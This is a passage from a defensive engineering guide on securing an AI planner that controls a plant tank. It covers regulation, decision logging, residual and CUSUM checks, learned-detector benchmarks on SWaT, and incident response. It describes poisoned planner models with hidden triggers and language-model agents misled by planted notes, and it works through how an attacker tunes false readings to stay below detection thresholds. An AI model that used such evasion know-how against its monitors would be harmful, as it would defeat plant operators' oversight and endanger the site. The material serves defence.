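The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, so it will usually apply to a planner that a plant buys but not to one it builds for itself. The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It is less clear whether a poisoned model counts as a vulnerability if the software around it has no flaw. This uncertainty is another reason for the supply contract to define reportable faults by their effect on the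 plant.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machinery that contains such systems. A planner with no safety function does not need this assessment, as long as conventional equipment provides the protection. Where the risks call for it, the regulation also requires machinery control systems, with or without AI, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

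In North America, owners of the high-voltage electricity system must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The standards have no separate category for learned models. They cover a computer if its loss or misuse would affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A planner that sets a generator's output could easily meet that test. A planner that manages a cooling-water tank and needs 57 minutes to cause a trip might not. Many of the rules would still apply to it, however, if it shared a protected network with equipment that meets the test.

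For the more important systems, NERC's rules require owners to authorise and document changes to the installed software. Whether a retrained model counts as such a change is debatable, but treating it as one is safer. Since 1 April 2026, owners have also had to control vendors' remote access to many of the less important systems. This access can include the connection a vendor uses to update a planner.

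Assessors in the United States also need to account for a change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the new term keeps the existing legal definition for now, so it covers ordinary learned planners as well as frontier models. Laws, contracts and guidance from before the order keep their wording. Searches for new US guidance should therefore include both terms, and contracts that cite such guidance should state that the terms mean the same thing.

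## Monitoring the running planner and responding to an attack

Once the planner controls the tank's outflow, plant staff have to keep checking that the assumptions in its assurance case still hold. They need records of the planner's decisions, checks that run while it operates, and a rehearsed way to take over from it.

Some owners don't know whether their AI can write to the plant's control systems. The SANS Institute, a US security training organisation, surveyed industrial companies about AI threats. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 26% of AI deployments in operation could write to control systems, most of them through the cloud, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. These deployments usually combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and SANS found that none of the three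 documents what the combination can do. Network traffic shows whether a planner is writing to the controller, but an engineer has to try a harmless write from the planner's account to find out whether it can.

### What to record

CISA and its partners advise owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, under an identity that no person or ordinary machine shares. For each of the tank's 96 daily decisions, the log should contain

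- the readings the planner received, with their number and time;
- the model version and the hash of its file;
- the outflow it requested;
- what the PLC did with the request, and the outflow the meter then showed;
- any override, with the operator's name and reason.

For a language-model agent, each entry also needs the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved and every tool call. A year of the tank's decisions takes up about 70 megabytes, at roughly 2 kilobytes an entry, so there is little reason to delete any. The plant should also keep the minute-by-minute readings, because an attack can begin and end between two decisions.

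Abbas and Xu point out that ordinary PLCs generally do not reveal which program changed a variable, so the broker is a good place to create these entries. It should send each entry over a one-way link to a store that neither the planner's account nor the historian's administrators can alter. The broker's and PLC's clocks must also agree. If the PLC's clock is two minutes behind, the log will show the valve moving before the command that moved it.

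Many plants discover too late that they have no such records. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, 30% of Dragos's incident responses in 2025 began with only a suspicion that something was wrong, and most lacked the data to confirm an attack. Help Net Security reports that after a break-in at a US utility in May 2025, investigators could not tell whether the attackers had moved towards the control systems, because the neighbouring networks kept too few records.

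### Four things to watch

| What to watch | What it can reveal on the tank | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | An unknown computer sending setpoints to the PLC | A false reading that arrives over a permitted link |
| Measurements against physics | A level transmitter that reads too low | A poisoned model acting on true readings |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Readings unlike any in the training data | A hidden trigger made of ordinary readings |
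| Commands against a reference controller | A poisoned model that keeps the tank too full | A false level that misleads both controllers |

**Network traffic.** The planner reads one buffer and sends one request every 15 minutes, so an engineer can list its expected traffic and set an alert for anything else, including a second request in the same interval. Listing permitted traffic works better here than looking for known malware. In the SANS survey, 58% of respondents had seen malware that adapts to avoid detection in OT, and only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. A program's name is also poor evidence that the program is legitimate. Abbas and Xu cite a 2026 warning from the NSA and its partners about attackers who disguised AI-generated attack scripts as legitimate monitoring tools.

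**Unfamiliar inputs.** A planner is least predictable on inputs unlike its training data. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe two simple checks for such inputs. The first tests whether each reading lies within the range seen in normal operation. The second measures the distance from the current readings to the most similar training record, which can reveal an unusual combination of individually normal readings.

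Suppose the tank's level is 3.4 m and its outflow is 0.5 m³/min, and the closest training record has a level of 3.2 m and an outflow of 0.9 m³/min. Because the units differ, the engineer divides each difference by that measurement's usual variation, say 0.5 m for level and 0.2 m³/min for outflow. The scaled differences are 0.4 and 2.0, so the distance is √(0.4² + 2.0²), or about 2.0. If nearly all of last year's readings were within 0.3 of a training record, this one deserves attention. The cause may be a new production schedule rather than an attack, so a sensible first response is to restrict the planner to outflows from 0.8 to 1.2 m³/min.

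Even while the planner is in charge, the fallback controller can calculate the outflow it would choose at every decision, which gives engineers a reference for checking the planner's commands. The two will often differ, because the planner is meant to improve on the fallback. Engineers can learn the usual difference during silent running, then set an alarm for differences that are larger than usual, persist, and push the level towards a trip.

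This check catches the planner whose altered score makes it hold the tank at 3.7 m. With an inflow of 1.0, that planner orders an outflow of 1.0, which the level rule accepts. The fallback would order 1.5 at that level, so the two orders differ by 0.5 at every decision.

If the planner predicts the tank level 15 minutes ahead, engineers can detect slow drift by plotting its average prediction error each week. A rise from 0.02 to 0.06 m over three months suggests that the pump, the transmitter or the process has changed. CISA and its partners want owners to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. For the tank, these might be an average error above 0.1 m, or more than two corrections by the level rule in a day.

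### Residuals and the cumulative-sum test

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value predicted from physics or from other sensors. The tank needs an inflow meter for this. The level residual, calculated every minute, is then

residual = measured level − previous measured level − (inflow − outflow) ÷ 20.

If the inflow is 1.2 and the outflow is 1.0, the level should rise by 0.01 m in one minute. If the transmitter shows no rise, the residual is −0.01 m.

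The simplest test raises an alarm when the size of one residual exceeds a limit, perhaps 0.02 m. An attacker who makes the reading fall behind by 0.015 m every minute never sets it off. The cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, adds up small errors instead. In the form that *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) gives, it uses the size of the residual and ignores its sign:

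sum = max(0, previous sum + |residual| − tolerance)

The tolerance stops ordinary noise from accumulating. When the sum passes a threshold, the alarm sounds and the sum returns to zero. With a tolerance of 0.01 m and a threshold of 0.05 m, the attacker's change of 0.015 m each minute adds 0.005 m a minute to the sum. The alarm sounds after 11 minutes, when the reading is 0.165 m too low.

*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes how to choose the two settings. The tolerance has to be large enough that the sum does not keep growing in normal operation, and the threshold then determines how often false alarms occur. An attacker who knows the settings can avoid setting off the alarm. If the false reading falls behind the true level by just under 0.01 m a minute, the sum stays at zero. After an hour the reading is almost 0.6 m too low, more than the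 0.55 m at which the switching monitor could still prevent an overflow.

Halving the tolerance would halve the attacker's progress, but noise would then set off more alarms. A better addition is a second check over a longer period. Every minute, it compares the change in level over the past hour with the total flow in and out during that hour. If both flow meters are accurate to 1%, their errors are at most 0.012 on an inflow of 1.2 and 0.015 on an outflow of 1.5. The largest error over the hour is therefore

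(0.012 + 0.015) × 60 ÷ 20 = 0.081 m.

An alarm at 0.1 m leaves a little room for noise in the level reading. A bias that grows by 0.01 m a minute reaches 0.1 m in 10 minutes. If the meters' errors offset 0.08 m of the bias, the alarm triggers after about 18 minutes. In both cases, the hourly check detects an attack that the one-minute test would never detect, provided the flow meters are sound.

A patient attacker can stay below this limit as well, by increasing the error by just under 0.1 m an hour. After eight hours the reading is almost 0.8 m too low. Lengthening the period doesn't help, since the flow meters' errors could total 1.9 m over a day. The plant needs another measurement of the level itself, and the SIS already has one. If each transmitter is accurate to 0.05 m, readings that haven't been tampered with differ by at most 0.1 m. An alarm that triggers above that difference will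 detect a false reading by the time it is 0.2 m out, however slowly the attacker works.

### How many false alarms to expect

A check that runs once a minute runs 525,600 times a year. If 0.1% of those runs give a false alarm, the plant gets about 526 false alarms a year, or about one every 17 hours. Ten such checks would produce about 14 a day.

An alarm from such a check is almost never a real attack. If the tank were attacked once every ten years, operators would see more than 5,000 false alarms for each true one. CISA and its partners ask owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

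One check's error rate would have to fall to about 0.0023% for it to raise only one false alarm a month. Raising the threshold achieves this, but lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected. The plant could instead raise an alarm only after the residual has exceeded its limit three times in a row. This adds a two-minute delay, during which the level could rise 0.07 m at worst-case flows. The reduction in false alarms is hard to predict because successive errors often share a cause, such as foam under the transmitter, which makes three in a row much more common than if the errors were independent.

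It helps to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single residual alarm can go into the log. If the hourly balance also fails, an operator should look at the tank. A disagreement with the SIS transmitter is strong enough evidence for the PLC to remove the planner from control immediately. If every alarm caused a handover, there would be 526 handovers a year, and operators would probably disable the check.

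### What learned detectors achieve on SWaT

A refinery has too many sensors for engineers to write a balance equation for each, so researchers train models to learn how the measurements normally move together. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination* (2026) notes that normal behaviour is repetitive and easy to record, while examples of varied attacks are scarce. Most of these models therefore train on normal data and give high anomaly scores to anything unusual.

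The usual testbed is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a six-stage research plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *PhaseNet++* (2026) describes the plant as using real PLCs, sensors and actuators for chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. Researchers have recorded both normal operation and staged attacks there.

Papers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack readings that the detector flags, and has a maximum of 1. Many papers first apply point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flagged any moment of it, on the reasoning that one alarm may be enough for an operator to act. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises the score for the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

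Sarfraz and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They scored published detectors and much simpler methods on SWaT, with and without the adjustment.

| Method | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer (deep learning) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| GDN (deep learning) | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.895 | 0.833 |
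| Distance to nearest training record | 0.847 | 0.782 |
| Range check on each sensor | 0.234 | 0.231 |

With point adjustment, random guessing beats every other method. A coin flip at every reading is almost certain to flag some moment of a long attack, and the adjustment then counts the rest of the attack as detected. Without the adjustment, principal component analysis has the best result in the table. This standard technique summarises the sensor readings with a smaller set of combinations and measures what the summary leaves out. The range check does barely better than guessing, so a plant should also use the distance check to detect unfamiliar inputs.

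Even the unadjusted scores overstate real performance, because Sarfraz and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing each alarm threshold after seeing the test data, which a working plant cannot do. They also cite Eamonn Keogh, a critic of these benchmarks, who argues that researchers should stop using SWaT because it is flawed and unreliable.

Better metrics exist, but suppliers can still inflate their scores on some of them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacements for point adjustment on six other collections of recordings. A single attempt at random guessing rarely scored close to a real detector on any of these metrics. On affiliation-F1, however, the best of three random attempts scored close to a real detector on a quarter of the recordings. Metrics that track precision and recall were mostly robust to this. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions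 of a detector the supplier tried before reporting a score.

The research also covers few plants. *SoK* (Lamberts and Pennekamp, 2023) reviewed 609 publications on industrial intrusion detection and found that they used an average of 1.3 datasets each.

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how learned detectors behave as a plant changes. The researchers applied a common measure of unusual residuals to five detectors and set a threshold that flagged 1% of the normal training data. Four of the detectors flagged about 80% of later normal data from SWaT. On a tank checked once a minute, that rate would produce about 1,150 false alarms a day. The fifth detector, GeCo, which builds explicit process models from normal data, flagged 1.3%.

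Updating a detector's model of normal operation can improve detection or make it worse. On WADI, a related water-distribution testbed, updating substantially improved how well three of the five detectors separated attacks from normal operation. On SWaT, it reduced the chance that GeCo scored an attack reading higher than a normal one from 89% to 52%, where 50% is guessing. Shi and colleagues warn that an update can lead a detector to treat a long attack as normal, and SWaT includes an attack that lasted ten hours. A plant should therefore update its detector only after an engineer has found a harmless cause for the change in readings.

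Small attacks are hard for every method to detect. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.832 on SWaT but 0.615 on WADI. Three of WADI's 15 attacks shifted the readings by less than the normal noise, so no detector that uses only those readings can reliably find them.

A good test score is also a poor guide to how many alarms will be real in a working plant, where attacks are much rarer than in the test data. In the *PhaseNet++* test, about one recording window in five contains an attack. If a detector catches 75% of attack windows and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, about 95% of its alarms in that test are correct. If the same detector checks a tank once a minute, and the tank is under attack for one hour a year, it raises about 45 correct alarms and 5,256 false ones that year, so fewer than 1% are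 correct. Learned detectors are still useful for prompting investigations at a plant with hundreds of sensors, but a failed mass-balance check or a disagreement between the tank's two level transmitters is a better reason to take control away from the planner.

### Stuxnet and the data an attacker can rewrite

All the checks described so far can fail if the attacker controls the data they use. Stuxnet is the best-known example. Abbas and Xu recount that it hid the centrifuges' behaviour from the plant's monitoring while it damaged them. Staff who trusted their displays therefore had no reason to intervene.

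An intruder who controls the tank's PLC could do the same by closing the outlet and sending the screen and historian a copy of yesterday's readings. Those levels and flows came from a real tank, so they satisfy the mass balance. The residual stays near zero, the inputs look familiar, and the planner's commands seem reasonable, while the tank reaches the trip in 33 minutes.

An attacker can also falsify readings without replaying old data. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) notes that a cumulative-sum test often misses attackers who disturb the process and subtract the effect from the readings. If the attacker's model of the plant is slightly wrong, the subtraction leaves a small residual, but noise can hide it. Suppose the attacker believes the tank's base is 19 square metres instead of 20 and cuts the outflow so that the true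 level rises by 0.035 m a minute. The subtraction is then wrong by 0.0018 m a minute, well within the cumulative-sum test's tolerance. The hourly balance takes about 54 minutes to detect the attack, which is three minutes before the trip.

Like the switching monitor, these checks therefore need at least one measurement that the attacker cannot reach. On the tank, the SIS transmitter can supply it over its one-way link. A sight glass is even cheaper, and nobody can alter its reading over a network.

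### Taking control and finding the cause

The plant's incident plan should include how to bypass or replace the AI, as CISA and its partners advise. The order of the response steps matters because some destroy information that others need.

Operators should first switch to the fallback controller without waiting for a diagnosis, because an unnecessary switch loses only some efficiency. They should block the planner's requests at the broker but leave the planner running, since turning it off would erase its memory.

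If the level reading is in doubt, the fallback may make the same mistake as the planner. The operator can then fix the outflow at 1.2. The level cannot rise, because the inflow never exceeds 1.2. At the lowest inflow, the level falls by 0.02 m a minute, so a tank at its normal level takes at least 100 minutes to reach the lower trip. If someone may have altered the PLC's program or the outflow meter, even that setpoint is unreliable, and an operator has to work the valve at the tank.

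While the tank is stable, and before anyone restarts a computer, someone should save the evidence. This includes the planner's memory and model file, the broker's log, the PLC program, and copies of the readings from every place that stores them. If the planner is a language-model agent, they should also save the maintenance notes and manuals it had read, because whoever planted a note may later edit it.

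Investigators have to distinguish drift from an attack. Drift usually develops over weeks and has a physical cause that maintenance staff can find, such as a worn pump. An attack is more likely to begin suddenly or soon after a remote login, and copies of the same reading may disagree. But a patient attacker can imitate drift, and dirt on a transmitter can look like a deliberate bias.

Replaying the log can narrow this down. Suppose the log shows that the planner read a level of 3.4 m and ordered 0.7. An engineer gives the same input history to an archived copy of the approved model:

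- If the copy also orders 0.7, the running model is probably unaltered. Either the reading was false or the approved model was already bad.
- If the copy orders 1.1, someone has changed the model, its software or the log.

This works well for a trained policy, which always gives the same output for the same input. A language-model agent may need many repetitions, and even then the answer is only a probability.

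A technician should next check the sensors without using the suspect network. A measuring tape gives the level directly. If the liquid is water, a pressure gauge at the base should show about 24.5 kilopascals when the level is 2.5 m. To test the outflow meter, the technician can close the inlet for ten minutes with the outflow set to 1.0. The level should fall by 0.5 m on the tape. The technician should also check the transmitter's settings, because someone may have changed its range instead of its signal.

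The plant should wait until then to restore a known model, using its rehearsed rollback, and reload the PLC from an offline copy. It also has to close the route the attacker used and replace any stolen passwords, or the attacker can return. Michael Hoffman of SANS reports that almost 20% of industrial incidents in its 2025 survey took more than a month to fix, so the fallback has to be good enough to run the tank for weeks.

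The plant should write the conditions for reconnecting the planner before any incident, when nobody is losing production. For the tank, they could be that

1. investigators have identified the cause and closed the way in;
2. the two level transmitters have agreed for a week;
3. the restored model has met the same conditions as a retrained one;
4. the three people with a veto agree.

If nobody finds the cause, the planner might return to service only with narrow limits and after the plant has added an independent measurement to check whatever reading was in doubt.

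### Running the plant by hand

If the intruder reached the PLC or the DCS, the fallback is unavailable too, and people have to run the process. In a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes were fully capable of sustaining safe production for more than 48 hours without central control, while 34% said partially capable and 40% did not know (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure*, 2026).

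Security chiefs were more confident than practitioners. All the chiefs who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers fully compromised the office network, with 62% expecting to rely temporarily on manual controls. SANS surveyed far fewer chiefs and asked them a somewhat different question, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the practitioners' answers still matter because they would run the manual controls.

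More organisations seem to have a plan for manual operation than could carry it out for two days. In a 2023 survey, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running with reduced or manual control during an incident. Many of those exercises may have been short or have left out the operators. In the 2026 survey, security leaders said their exercises required IT security staff 83% of the time, but plant managers, frontline engineers and operators only 58% of the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) relays SANS's advice to test at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand.

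For the tank, a drill can start with the operator screen switched off and one person at the outlet valve with a sight glass. If the outflow stays at 1.0, the level can change by at most 0.3 m in half an hour, so a reading every 30 minutes is enough. Over 48 hours that is 96 readings, which one person per shift can easily manage. With ten tanks, the same person would have to walk between gauges and read one every three minutes, so the plant would need more staff. A first drill might last four hours in daylight. Later drills should include a night and a change of shift, because people may forget to pass on at the handover which way the level was moving.

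The drill should also take place without the most experienced operator. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Written valve positions for the highest and lowest inflow would let a newer operator start safely.

Manual operation also depends on phone and radio calls, which attackers can now fake. In the SANS survey on AI threats, one in five respondents had encountered social engineering of site staff that used deepfakes. Plants often approve field changes because someone recognises the caller's voice. An operator told to close the tank's outlet should call back on a known number before touching the valve.
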